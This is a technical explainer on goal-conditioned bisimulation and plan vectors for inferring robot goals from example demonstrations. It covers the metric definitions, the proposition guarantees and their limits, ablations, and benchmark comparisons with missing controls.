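Subtraction alone achieved little, since plan vectors trained without the additional losses did no better than TECNet on sums. With only the pair loss, they handled long references well but almost always failed on sums. This is probably because the pair loss makes vectors for the same task similar and vectors for different tasks dissimilar, but doesn't require them to add up.

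In a second simulator, an arm moved four cubes and a box with a lid. The encoder received the objects' positions as numbers, and subtraction alone was enough. Without additional losses, plan vectors succeeded at 52% of the sums of two single-skill tasks, compared with 22% for a fixed vector. With both losses, plan vectors succeeded at 56%. The two approaches did about equally well on single references. The results may differ from those in the grid world because a change in position is already a difference between numbers, whereas the grid-world encoder had to work from pixels.

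In a smaller experiment, the agent had to visit landmarks in a first-person 3D world. When the goal was the sum of two tasks with two landmarks each, the plan-vector agent succeeded 64% of the time and TECNet never succeeded.

Devin and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors can't record order. In one of their examples, the agent has to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in, and they expect the policy to learn that the box must be empty first. They also exclude tasks that end where they began, such as lifting a block and putting it back. That restriction would apply to any method that uses only the start and end of a task, since they look the same in these cases.

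A more practical limit is that the training data already contained the analogies. Each demonstration was paired with another of the same task and included the expert's actions. The tests used longer tasks and new combinations, all built from skills the agent had practised.

### The case against word arithmetic

Part of the appeal of this approach came from word analogies, which turned out to be weaker than they first seemed. The usual test computes king − man + woman and picks the nearest word, excluding the three input words. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed that restriction. In 93% of cases, the offset moved the vector so little that the nearest word was still the one it had been added to, such as "king" when woman − man is added to king.

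Linzen also tried ignoring the example and returning the nearest neighbour of the query word. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Even moving in the opposite direction gave the right plural in 45% of cases.

Reversing the questions exposed another weakness. Accuracy was 69% from an American city to its state, but 17% from the state to the city. If the relation were a constant difference, subtracting it should work as well as adding it. Linzen's explanation is that many cities share one state, so their differences from it can't all be the same.

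Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that accuracy on 98,000 questions covering 40 relations fell as the answer got further from the query word. The differences were also irregular. When the researchers tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell", only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. The others led to words like "marries" and "fiancée". A method that learned from many pairs at once did much better, which suggests that the vectors held the information but not as a constant difference. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agreed that the standard test is flawed, but with better measures they found some regular structure in several popular embeddings.

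The excluded answers don't matter for control. If the example barely moves the vector, a robot leaves the drawer shut and fails, so this can't inflate its success rate. Devin and colleagues also trained their vectors with a loss that encouraged them to add up, which the word embeddings didn't have. In the grid world, this loss raised success at 1 + 1 from 31% to 71%.

The baseline that ignores the example matters more, because a robot in a room with one shut drawer could do well by always opening it. Jang and colleagues checked for this by including an arm that grabbed any object. Devin and colleagues don't report results for a policy without a reference, but their tasks were lists of up to four skills drawn from a set of five, so guessing would seldom work.

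The differences are irregular for agent tasks too. Closing drawers from different positions is like going from cities to states, because many starting points lead to one kind of end and the required change varies. A trained policy can learn to handle some of this variation, as the method that used many word pairs did, but one example pair still gives it only one difference.

People's judgments don't fit the geometry perfectly either. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and varied which pair came first. Order had a significant effect in 77 of the 500 comparisons, when about 25 would be expected by chance. "Hairdresser is to comb" followed by "pitcher is to baseball" scored 6.1 out of 7, but 4.8 in the opposite order. The usual measures of similarity between two differences give the same result in either order. They therefore can't reflect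 that a person may accept the carrot as an example for the radish more readily than the reverse.

### What later work kept

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They used small networks, and most of the control tests ran in simple simulators. Researchers have continued to use the arithmetic in work on images. Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023) applied it to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract visual puzzles, in *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) reports that they had limited success on complex puzzles, and investigates whether general-purpose vision networks already contain usable differences without special training.

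In control, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues kept the difference ψ(g) − ψ(s) but trained it to match a separate description of the task, learned from rewards and dynamics. They found that training worked better when they first subtracted the description of a finished task from this target, which makes the target zero when the start and goal are the same. Kim and colleagues also use differences between vectors, but their vectors reflect the number of steps between states.

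## How does goal-conditioned bisimulation turn an example into a goal?

Goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB) trains two encoders. The first, φ(s, g), encodes what has to happen between a task's start s and its goal g. The second, ψ(s), encodes a single state and is trained so that the difference ψ(g) − ψ(s) is close to φ(s, g). To follow an example, the agent combines the example's φ encoding with the ψ encoding of its own current state. This only works if φ gives analogous tasks similar encodings. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues took their criterion for similarity from bisimulation, an older way of deciding when two states are equivalent.

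### When two states are equivalent

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the study of processes that run side by side. As Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, recounts, Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to decision problems in 2003. A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Two states s and t can share a group only if two conditions hold for every action a:

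1. The immediate rewards are equal: R(s, a) = R(t, a).
2. The chances of landing in each group are equal: P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C.

Two states are equivalent if they give the same reward now and lead to equivalent states. If the reward is for opening a drawer, a state with a red drawer and one with a white drawer can be equivalent when the drawers slide in the same direction and are equally far open, because the difference in colour doesn't matter.

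Groups are all or nothing. If the gripper slips in 10% of pulls at one drawer and 11% at the other, the drawers no longer share a group, and probabilities estimated from data hardly ever match exactly. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the groups with a distance, called a bisimulation metric:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(d)(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If actions are deterministic, W is the distance between the two next states. Since d appears on both sides of the equation, it is usually computed by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge, with equivalent states at distance 0.

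Castro describes two problems with this metric. Computing it exactly requires listing every state, and the amount of computation grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, which rules out camera images. The metric is also pessimistic, because the maximum includes actions that no sensible agent would take. In one of his examples, two states have the same optimal value, 10K for some reward K, but the best action is labeled a in one state and b in the other. The metric compares actions with the same label, so it puts the states 10K apart. The same problem arises with the east-facing and north-facing drawers from earlier.

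Castro's alternative compares only what a given policy π does:

d^π(s, t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W(d^π)(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

Here r^π(s) is the average reward that π earns from one step in s, and P^π(· | s) is the distribution of the state it reaches. If π pushes east at the first drawer and north at the second, the formula compares the results of those two pushes, so the action labels no longer matter. Castro also proved that the distance limits how far apart the values of two states can be:

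|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t)

He trained a network to output this distance for any two states, but did not change how the states were described. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains the encoder so that the distance between two encoded images approximates the bisimulation distance. GCB adapts DBC to tasks.

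### From states to tasks

An ordinary bisimulation relation assumes a single reward function, whereas a goal-conditioned problem has a different one for every goal. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues therefore compare pairs. Two tasks (s_i, g_i) and (s_j, g_j) are equivalent if, for every action a:

1. R(s_i, a, g_i) = R(s_j, a, g_j).
2. P(C | s_i, a) = P(C | s_j, a) for every group C.

The paper's definition describes C as a group of states, although the relation is meant to group tasks. The proofs in the appendix resolve this by treating each pair (s, g) as one state of a larger decision problem. An action changes s but not the goal g, and the agent earns its reward on reaching (g, g). Bisimulation between tasks is then ordinary bisimulation between states of the larger problem.

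The distance between tasks follows Castro's pattern, with a policy π(s, g) that receives the goal:

d^π(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W(P(· | s_i, π(s_i, g_i)), P(· | s_j, π(s_j, g_j)))

where r_i is the reward for the policy's action in the first task and r_j in the second.

Suppose the policy opens one drawer in three steps and another in five, nothing is random, and each handle stays at its goal once it gets there. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … for the first task and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, … for the second. They differ at the third and fourth steps, so with γ = 0.9 the distance is 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54. If both drawers took three steps to open, the distance would be 0, whatever their colours and positions.

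### Training the pair encoder

The record consists of single steps (s, a, s′, r, g): a state, the action taken there, the next state, the reward and the goal of that attempt. Training draws a batch of 256 steps and shuffles a copy of it, so that each step i gets a random partner j. It then adjusts φ to reduce

L_φ = ( ‖φ(s_i, g_i) − φ(s_j, g_j)‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ ‖φ̄(s_i′, g_i) − φ̄(s_j′, g_j)‖₂ )²

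The subscript 1 marks the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, and the subscript 2 marks straight-line length. The bar over φ means that training treats that term as a fixed target and changes only the first term.

Suppose neither step reaches its goal, and the encodings of the two next tasks are 2 apart. With the discount of 0.99 that Hansen-Estruch and colleagues used, the current encodings should be 1.98 apart. If they are 2.5 apart, the loss is 0.52², or about 0.27, and training moves the encodings closer. If exactly one step reaches its goal, the target distance is 2.98 instead. Differences in reward first separate the tasks that are about to end, and over many batches this separation spreads back to earlier states.

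This loss has no Wasserstein distance because each recorded step contains only one next state. DBC instead trains a model to predict a distribution over next states and compares the predictions (its loss is given in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, 2021). Using a single next state is exact when neither the policy nor the environment is random. But the expert that produced GCB's recorded data was noisy, so two attempts at the same task could go differently. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier method that also works from samples does not, in general, give two views of the same underlying state a distance of zero. φ can therefore be only approximately invariant to a repaint.

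The rewards and next states also come from what the expert did, whereas the distance above is defined for the policy the agent is learning. This makes little difference as long as the expert and the policy behave alike.

### Why the pair encoder is not enough

φ needs both halves of a task. At test time the agent has its own state s but no g, so it cannot compute φ(s, g). It can compute φ(s_a, g_a) from the example pair, but that vector contains nothing about the agent's own drawer. It also stays the same for the whole attempt. A policy with no other input would pick its actions from the same vector at every step, wherever the arm was.

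The agent also can't add φ(s_a, g_a) to its state, because φ doesn't encode a state by itself. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues conclude that a metric over pairs cannot recombine a familiar change with a new starting point. They tested φ alone, a version they call GC-DBC, only with true goal images. It succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on a task with one drawer, compared with 53.3% for the full method. The full method therefore also does better in new scenes when the goal is known, but this comparison doesn't test recombination directly.

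### Training the state encoder

The second encoder, ψ, takes one state. Its loss is

L_ψ = ( [φ̄(s, g) − φ̄(g, g)] − [ψ(g) − ψ(s)] )²

The bars again mean that φ stays fixed, so φ shapes ψ but not vice versa. The term on the right is the difference between two vectors that the previous section discussed. If φ gives the same vector to opening the first drawer and opening the second, then ψ has to place the two pairs of states so that their differences also match.

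Subtracting φ(g, g), the encoding of a finished task, removes an arbitrary constant vector from the target. L_φ contains only differences between encodings, so adding the same vector k to every output of φ doesn't change the loss. For a finished task, the right-hand side is zero because ψ(g) − ψ(g) = 0, and the subtraction makes the target zero too. Without it, φ(g, g) itself would have to be zero, which L_φ doesn't ensure.

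Differences between ψ vectors always add up over successive tasks and change sign when a task is reversed, but L_φ doesn't make the output of φ behave that way. Where the two conflict, the differences between ψ vectors can only approximate the output of φ.

### Training the policy

In the same round of training, the agent updates a policy π(ψ(s), φ(s, g)). Hansen-Estruch and colleagues used implicit Q-learning, a method for offline reinforcement learning, though they note that GCB could work with others. To limit distribution shift, implicit Q-learning evaluates only actions that the record contains. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes the method as three steps, which look like this with a goal added:

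1. Fit Q(s, a, g), the value of a recorded action, to r + γV(s′, g).
2. Fit V(s, g), the value of the state, to the better of the recorded actions there. The loss is the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g), 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, each with the weight exp(β(Q − V)), so that it copies good actions more than bad ones.

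The second step fits an expectile, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes as the solution to an asymmetric least-squares problem. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1. Ordinary least squares gives V = 0.5. With τ = 0.7, the value Hansen-Estruch and colleagues chose, the fit penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and V = 0.7. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. In the third step, with β = 3, the better action gets about 20 times the weight of the worse one.

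### Replacing the goal with the example

At test time, the agent encodes the example once and uses φ(s_a, g_a) where it would have used φ(s, g). It picks its actions from

π(ψ(s), φ(s_a, g_a))

and updates only ψ(s) as it moves. This works to the extent that φ(s_a, g_a) is close to what φ(s, g) would have been. The goal that the agent infers never appears as a picture or even as a vector of its own, because the policy goes straight from the example to actions.

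To see which goal an example implies, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues added the vectors ψ(s) and φ(s_a, g_a), then found the image in a test set whose ψ vector was closest to the sum. Strictly, the sum should also subtract φ(g, g), since ψ learned its differences with that term removed. When the example showed a finger pressing the button, they retrieved an image of a pressed button in roughly the agent's own arrangement, and when it showed a drawer being closed, they retrieved a closing drawer. Their project page also includes a failure. These pictures were selected, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it succeeds.

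The substitution creates a problem that using the true goal would not. In training, s is the expert's state at that step, so φ(s, g) describes what remains of the task, but at test time φ(s_a, g_a) describes the whole task. Suppose the example moves a handle by 0.3 and the agent has already pulled its own from 0.6 to 0.8. In training, that state would come with a code for the last 0.1, but the agent still receives the code for 0.3. The policy might still stop correctly, since ψ(s) can encode the handle's position, but it hasn't been trained on this combination of state and code. Devin and colleagues' plan vectors avoid the problem by subtracting what the agent has done so far.

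### What the propositions guarantee

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues support the method with four propositions. They call the first two simple extensions of earlier results, and derive them by applying theorems about states to the larger problem in which each task is a state.

Proposition 6.1 is about whether the distance exists. It assumes a policy that is "continuously improving", distances that stay bounded, and a weight c between 0 and 1. It takes the update

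F(d, π)(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j) = (1 − c)|r_i − r_j| + c W(d)(P^π(· | s_i), P^π(· | s_j))

which replaces an estimate d with a better one, and states that F has a least fixed point, a smallest distance that the update leaves unchanged. This fixed point is a goal-conditioned bisimulation metric for π. In other words, there is a well-defined distance for φ to learn.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues go further and say that training with L_φ will converge to this distance. The proposition doesn't establish that, because training differs from F in several ways.

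The first difference is that L_φ measures the distance between current tasks with the ℓ1 norm and between next tasks with the ℓ2 norm, as DBC does. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that the proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this combination. The ℓ2 norm is never larger than the ℓ1 norm, and for vectors of 256 numbers it is up to 16 times smaller. Each step back from the goal may therefore shrink the distance more than γ alone would, in which case rewards far in the future count for less than the formula implies.

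Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also question the assumption that the policy keeps improving. The policy works from the encoder's output, so it may stop improving if the encoder merges states that need different actions. In that case, the guarantee no longer applies.

The third problem is missing data, which matters most when the record is fixed. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an encoder can have zero loss on the whole record and still have the wrong distances. Their example has two recorded steps. Neither earns a reward, and nothing is recorded after the two next states. An encoder can put the current states at any distance C from each other and the next states at C/γ. Since C = 0 + γ · C/γ, the loss is zero, even if the correct distance is zero. Zang and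 colleagues proposed applying expectiles to the distances too and rescaling the rewards, and reported improvements for two bisimulation methods on two sets of offline tasks. GCB predates this work and has neither correction.

Sparse rewards also cause problems. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that, under a fixed policy, the largest possible distance is 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward. If no attempt in the record reached its goal, every reward would be 0, and an encoder that maps every task to the same point would have a perfect loss. GCB's record avoids this extreme because the expert usually succeeded. But distances can also grow without limit during training. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found this with DBC on a pole-balancing task that gives rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles. A standard method without bisimulation solved the same task. Limiting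 the length of the encodings fixed the problem on this task. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) still describes sparse rewards as a difficulty for this kind of metric.

Proposition 6.2 relates the distance to performance. For a given policy π and any two tasks,

|V^π(s_i, g_i) − V^π(s_j, g_j)| ≤ d^π(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j)

If the policy does well on one task, it will do about equally well on a second task that is close to the first. In the example with the drawers that take three and five steps, the values are 8.10 and 6.56. They differ by 1.54, exactly the distance between the tasks.

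The bound holds when the reward difference has weight 1 in the distance. In Proposition 6.1 the weight is 1 − c, and with c = γ = 0.9 the same two tasks are only 0.154 apart, which is less than the difference in their values. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the general form of the bound, in which the weight multiplies the left-hand side. To get a valid bound from Proposition 6.1, we therefore have to divide its distance by 1 − c, which multiplies the distance by 100 when c = 0.99.

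Even with the right scale, the proposition doesn't establish whether two goals correspond. Opening a drawer and pressing a button have the same value if the policy needs the same number of steps for each, and in a deterministic problem the distance between them is then 0. The bound also assumes that the policy receives the correct goal in both tasks. An agent that works from φ(s_a, g_a) doesn't, so we can't use the proposition to predict how often it will do the intended task.

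Proposition 6.3 states that learning with ψ converges to the optimal action values for any reward that depends only on the state, R: S → ℝ. It assumes that every state can serve as a goal (G = S), that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, ψ preserves enough information that a designer could train it on goals and then reuse it with a different reward, such as one for keeping a drawer half open.

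In the proof, a reward on states is a list of states with an amount for each, and the best policy for it can be written as a series of policies that each reach some state. If every state can be a goal, the goal-conditioned policies include all of these. This shows that goal-reaching policies would be enough, but it assumes that ψ keeps the information they need. The experiments also didn't meet the proof's assumptions that the data contain every action infinitely often and that every state can be a goal. The record had 50,000 steps, and the only goals were drawer positions and pressed buttons. If every state could be a goal, "the drawer is red" would be part of some goals, and ψ would have to keep the colour.

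Proposition 6.5 turns this into a bound. Let R give the amount α_k to each state g_k of a finite state space. Then for a given policy π,

|V_R^π(s_i) − V_R^π(s_j)| ≤ Σ_k α_k d^π(s_i, g_k; s_j, g_k)

Suppose an open drawer earns a reward of 2 and a pressed button earns 1, and two starting states are 0.5 apart with the first goal and 0.2 apart with the second. The two states' values under R then differ by at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. The proof assumes that no α_k is negative, so the bound needs |α_k| in place of α_k if R includes penalties.

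It also writes the value under R as a weighted sum of the values for the separate goals, which is correct if the policy behaves the same way whatever its goal. A goal-conditioned policy doesn't, because it goes to the drawer for one goal and to the button for the other, and it can't do both at once. Both tasks in each term also have the same goal g_k, so the proposition compares two starting points and doesn't directly apply to examples from another setting.

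### Which design choices mattered

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues changed one part of GCB at a time and compared the success rates during training. They used the task with the button and two drawers, except when testing vector length, for which they used the single drawer.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Not subtracting φ(g, g) in L_ψ | Much worse |
| ℓ2 instead of ℓ1 norm for current tasks in L_φ | Much worse |
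| Letting the policy method's value network (the critic) also adjust the encoder | Slightly worse |
| Predicting the next task with a learned model | Similar at its best, but less stable |
| Removing a small network that predicts the reward from φ | Very little difference |
| Vectors of 32 to 512 numbers | Little difference; 256 was best |

The subtraction helps, as expected from the argument about k. More surprisingly, the agent did far worse with ℓ2 in both places, even though the two norms in L_φ then match, which brings the loss closer to the theory. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues suspect that ℓ1 makes training more stable, but they didn't test this separately.

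GCB does not train its encoder with the critic's gradients, which would adjust the encoder to predict values better, because they were slightly harmful. The other representation methods in the comparison did use these gradients.

None of these changes removes the bisimulation loss while keeping everything else, so they don't show how much of GCB's success comes from it. A study by Luo and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it contributes much. They compared five methods that learn bisimulation-like distances on 34 simulated control tasks, with various kinds of visual and numerical noise. When they trained an encoder with the distance loss alone, the loss helped only marginally in filtering out the noise. For one of the most successful methods, much of the advantage came from a second loss for predicting the next encoding and from normalising the vectors. Their agents had one reward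 function per task and could collect new experience, so the loss may contribute more in GCB, where it compares many goals in a fixed record.

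## How well does it work when the true goal is withheld?

In GCB's main test, the agent gets an example pair instead of a picture of its own goal. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues built the test in a physics simulator with a model of the Sawyer robot arm. The arm faces two stacked drawers with a button on top. In some tasks it must slide the top drawer to a certain position, and in others it must press the button, which opens or closes the bottom drawer. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel camera image, and each action is a set of five numbers that move the gripper, turn it, and open or close it.

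### The test

The training data came from a scripted controller that knew each goal. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues added random noise to its actions and stopped each attempt when the arm reached the goal or after 75 steps. The 50,000 recorded steps therefore cover at least 667 attempts, each with a new random layout.

To create each test task, the researchers arranged a scene at random, had the scripted controller finish the job and saved the last image as the goal. Then they put the objects back and let the agent try. Under the reward rule, a drawer task is solved when the handle is within 0.05 units of its target. A button task is solved when the bottom drawer is within 0.05 units of its target and the button is within 0.008 units of its own.

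In the example pairs, the drawers were shifted and rotated by random amounts, and the colours and distractor objects usually changed too. The agent has to work out from the example whether to use the button or the drawer, and how far open the drawer should end up. It has to ignore the example's colours and distractor objects, and it can't copy the movements because its own drawer slides in a different direction.

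The comparison methods all used the same offline learning algorithm as GCB but encoded images differently. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image so that another network can redraw it, and CCVAE is a version that also uses the context. CPC and CURL train an encoder to tell related images from unrelated ones. For CPC, related images are close together in time, while for CURL they are altered copies of the same image. RAD simply trains on altered copies. The paper doesn't describe the last comparison method, Pixel.

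Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also ran every test with real video clips playing in the background. These are the success rates in per cent, with standard errors over five training runs:

| Method | True goal | Example pair | True goal, video | Example pair, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 44.0 ± 2.6 | 40.3 ± 4.1 | 32.2 ± 2.1 | 30.3 ± 2.7 |
| VAE | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 28.0 ± 2.4 | 11.5 ± 1.9 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
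| CCVAE | 45.2 ± 3.9 | 23.4 ± 1.2 | 22.5 ± 2.8 | 9.5 ± 0.9 |
| Plan vectors | 22.8 ± 2.4 | 17.6 ± 1.1 | 19.8 ± 1.3 | 12.1 ± 0.9 |
| CPC | 36.3 ± 4.2 | 14.8 ± 2.6 | 15.4 ± 2.3 | 14.5 ± 2.9 |
| CURL | 38.2 ± 3.8 | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 19.8 ± 2.2 | 12.3 ± 2.5 |
| RAD | 15.9 ± 3.6 | 15.7 ± 2.8 | 10.8 ± 1.8 | 11.0 ± 2.6 |
| Pixel | 11.7 ± 1.6 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 13.6 ± 2.7 | 12.1 ± 3.3 |

### What the numbers support

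GCB did better than the other methods when given example pairs, both with and without video. Without video, it led the VAE by 12.3 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points, so the lead is probably real, though five runs is a small sample. With video, GCB succeeded about twice as often as the next best method, and its lead of 15.8 points is about four standard errors.

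The VAE shows the effect of withholding the goal image most clearly. It had the highest score with the true goal, 8.2 points above GCB, but lost almost half of its successes with an example instead. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues remark that encoders trained to reconstruct images store appearance without relating it to function. That would explain both results, since a goal image shows the agent's own scene, whereas the example has different colours and objects.

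GCB lost 3.7 points without video and 1.9 with it. The standard error of the first difference is about 4.9 points, so the true loss could be zero or more than ten points. A small loss also isn't enough to show that a method can infer the goal from examples, because an agent that ignores its goal loses nothing when an example replaces it. RAD lost 0.2 points and Pixel gained 1.5, but both did badly throughout. GCB's result is more convincing because its score is high as well as stable.

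GCB's own two scores are also hard to compare because its policy takes a different input in each condition. With the true goal, it receives ψ(g). With an example, it receives φ(s_a, g_a) after training on φ(s, g). To isolate the effect of using an example, we would need to give the policy trained on φ(s, g) that same encoding of the true goal, but the table doesn't include this test. If that policy reached 60%, using an example would be lowering its score by about 20 points, and the similarity of 44.0 and 40.3 would be a coincidence.

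Other methods may have been at a disadvantage:

- The paper doesn't explain how the methods that encode one image at a time used an example pair. They may have received the example's end image as their goal, in which case they were trying to copy a scene with the wrong colours and the wrong layout. Or they may have added the difference between the example's two encodings to their own state, which would test the same arithmetic that GCB relies on.
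- Devin and colleagues designed plan vectors for training with pairs of demonstrations of the same task. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had no such pairs, so they trained the plan-vector network on single attempts. Its 17.6% therefore says little about plan vectors trained as intended.
- They compared most of GCB's design choices on the button-and-drawers task, the same kind of task that the example test uses. The paper doesn't say whether the other methods received similar tuning.

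### Missing controls

The most useful missing test would pair each starting scene with an unrelated example. Suppose the intended task is to press the button, but the example shows somebody closing a drawer. An agent that follows examples should close its drawer and fail the original task. If the agent's success rate at pressing the button stayed near 40%, it would be ignoring the example. Testing an agent without any example would provide another baseline.

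These controls matter because there are only two kinds of task. An agent that always presses the button can solve every button task without looking at the example, if it presses well. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues report neither the share of button tasks in the test nor separate success rates for buttons and drawers. Some drawer tasks may also require almost no movement. The target position is random, so it could fall within 0.05 units of where the handle already is, unless they excluded such cases.

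The weaker methods give a rough idea of how well an agent could score by guessing. When given an example and tested with video in the background, they all scored between 9.5% and 14.5%. If an agent that didn't understand the example would score about the same, GCB does much better than guessing. But the weaker methods may also be worse at controlling the arm, so their scores don't replace a control in which GCB itself receives the wrong example.

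The paper also doesn't say how far the drawers in the examples were shifted or rotated relative to the agent's own. If the shift was less than 0.05 units and the rotation small, an agent could succeed by moving its handle to where the example's handle ended up. Reporting success separately for small and large shifts would show whether the agent applies the example's change to its own scene or copies the example's end state.

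Even the most different examples came from the same simulator, with the same arm and the same kinds of drawers and button. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call their test environments unseen but "in-distribution", meaning that the agent has not seen these particular scenes, but the same random process generated them and the training scenes. They did not test examples that showed a hinged door opening or a human hand doing the task. They suggest that a broader definition of similarity might allow learning from third-person demonstrations and from different action spaces.

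### Tasks of equal length look the same

The distance between two tasks depends in part on how many steps the policy needs, which Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The effect follows from their definition of distance, but they don't work out how large it is.

Suppose that nothing is random, the policy is optimal, and the agent earns a reward of 1 on every step on which it reaches or remains at its goal. Each action then leads to a single next state, so the Wasserstein distance is simply the distance between the two next tasks, i′ and j′. The distance between tasks i and j becomes

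d(i, j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ d(i′, j′)

We can replace d(i′, j′) by the same formula and continue. If r_i(t) is the reward for task i on step t, this gives

d(i, j) = |r_i(1) − r_j(1)| + γ|r_i(2) − r_j(2)| + γ²|r_i(3) − r_j(3)| + …

Only the rewards are left to compare. If both tasks take n steps, both reward sequences consist of n − 1 zeros followed by ones, so every term in the distance is zero. Opening a drawer in 20 steps and pressing a button in 20 steps are therefore the same task under this metric.

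Now suppose task i takes m steps and task j takes n steps, with m smaller than n. The rewards differ from step m to step n − 1, and the distance is

d(i, j) = γᵐ⁻¹ + γᵐ + … + γⁿ⁻² = (γᵐ⁻¹ − γⁿ⁻¹) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the distance between a 20-step task and a 40-step task is (0.82617 − 0.67573) / 0.01, or about 15.04. Both tasks could be to open the same drawer, with the arm starting further away in the longer one. The metric therefore gives a distance of zero between a 20-step drawer task and a 20-step button task, but 15.04 between the 20-step and 40-step versions of the drawer task. A person giving an example would want the two drawer tasks to be close together and the button task to be further away.

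Under the same assumptions, the value of a task with n steps is γⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − γ), so the distance is exactly the difference between the two tasks' values. An encoder could therefore satisfy the loss for φ perfectly by outputting one number, the value of the task. The policy could work out from that number how long the example took, but not what was done in it, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

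If the agent earns the reward only once, on arrival, the two sequences differ on just two steps and the distance is γᵐ⁻¹ + γⁿ⁻¹. Tasks of 20 and 40 steps are then about 1.50 apart. Tasks of 20 and 21 steps are further apart, at about 1.64, even though their lengths are closer, because a reward at step 21 is discounted less than one at step 40. Tasks of equal length are still at distance 0.

### The strict relation separates too much

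The exact relation between tasks avoids this problem because it compares them under *every* action. A movement that presses the button doesn't open the drawer, so the relation distinguishes the two tasks even if they take equally long.

However, it also separates tasks that a person would call analogous, such as opening the east-facing and north-facing drawers from earlier. Suppose each drawer needs one push to open, a push in the wrong direction has no effect, and an open drawer stays open. Pushing east earns a reward of 1 at the east-facing drawer and 0 at the north-facing one. The same action earns different rewards, so the two tasks can't be equivalent.

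Requiring more pushes doesn't help. If each drawer needs two, a first push to the east earns no reward from either drawer, but the east-facing drawer then needs one more push while the north-facing drawer still needs two. The resulting tasks aren't equivalent, because only one can earn a reward immediately. The same argument applies to drawers that need three or more pushes.

We can also compare the distances. The distance that follows the policy is 0, because the policy opens each drawer on the first step. The strict metric allows the worst choice of action. If the agent pushes east at both drawers forever, the east-facing drawer earns 1 on every step and the other earns nothing. The distance is

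1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

for γ = 0.99, which is the largest distance possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

This affects the experiment because the example pairs had rotated drawers. The arm's commands include horizontal movements, so the command that opens the example's drawer usually isn't the one that opens the agent's. Under the exact definition, most of the drawer examples would therefore not be analogous to the agent's task. The definition does cover a drawer of another colour, or a scene in which the arm and the drawer have moved together without turning.

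Hansen-Estruch and colleagues cite the exact definition to explain why neighbouring tasks in their encoder are functionally similar. But the distance they use in training depends on the policy. This distance suits the experiment better, although it cannot distinguish a drawer task from a button task when both take the same number of steps.

### Why the encoder may still tell tasks apart

GCB would hardly have done so well if φ contained only the length of a task. There is also some visual evidence that φ contains more. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues encoded randomly chosen tasks and looked up their nearest neighbours in a small part of the record. In the pictures they show, neighbours differ in drawer colour and distractors but share the kind of task and the arm's position relative to its target. We would also expect similar arm positions from an encoder that measures only length, because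 arms equally far from their targets need about the same number of steps.

One possible explanation is that training does little to merge tasks of equal length. An untrained network already gives different encodings to a picture of a pressed button and a picture of an open drawer. Suppose two such tasks have equal rewards, and their encodings are 1 apart both now and at the next step. The loss compares the current distance of 1 with a target of 0.99, so the squared error is only 0.0001. If the encodings did not reflect a reward difference of 1, the squared error would be about 10,000 times as large.

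This calculation assumes that the two encodings differ in only one of their 256 numbers. If the same ℓ1 distance of 1 were spread evenly over all 256, the ℓ2 distance that the loss uses for the next tasks would be 1/16 and the squared error about 0.88. Training would quickly remove a difference spread out like this. So a distinction between buttons and drawers can survive for a long time mainly if the encoder stores it in a few numbers. Nobody has tested whether this happens in GCB.

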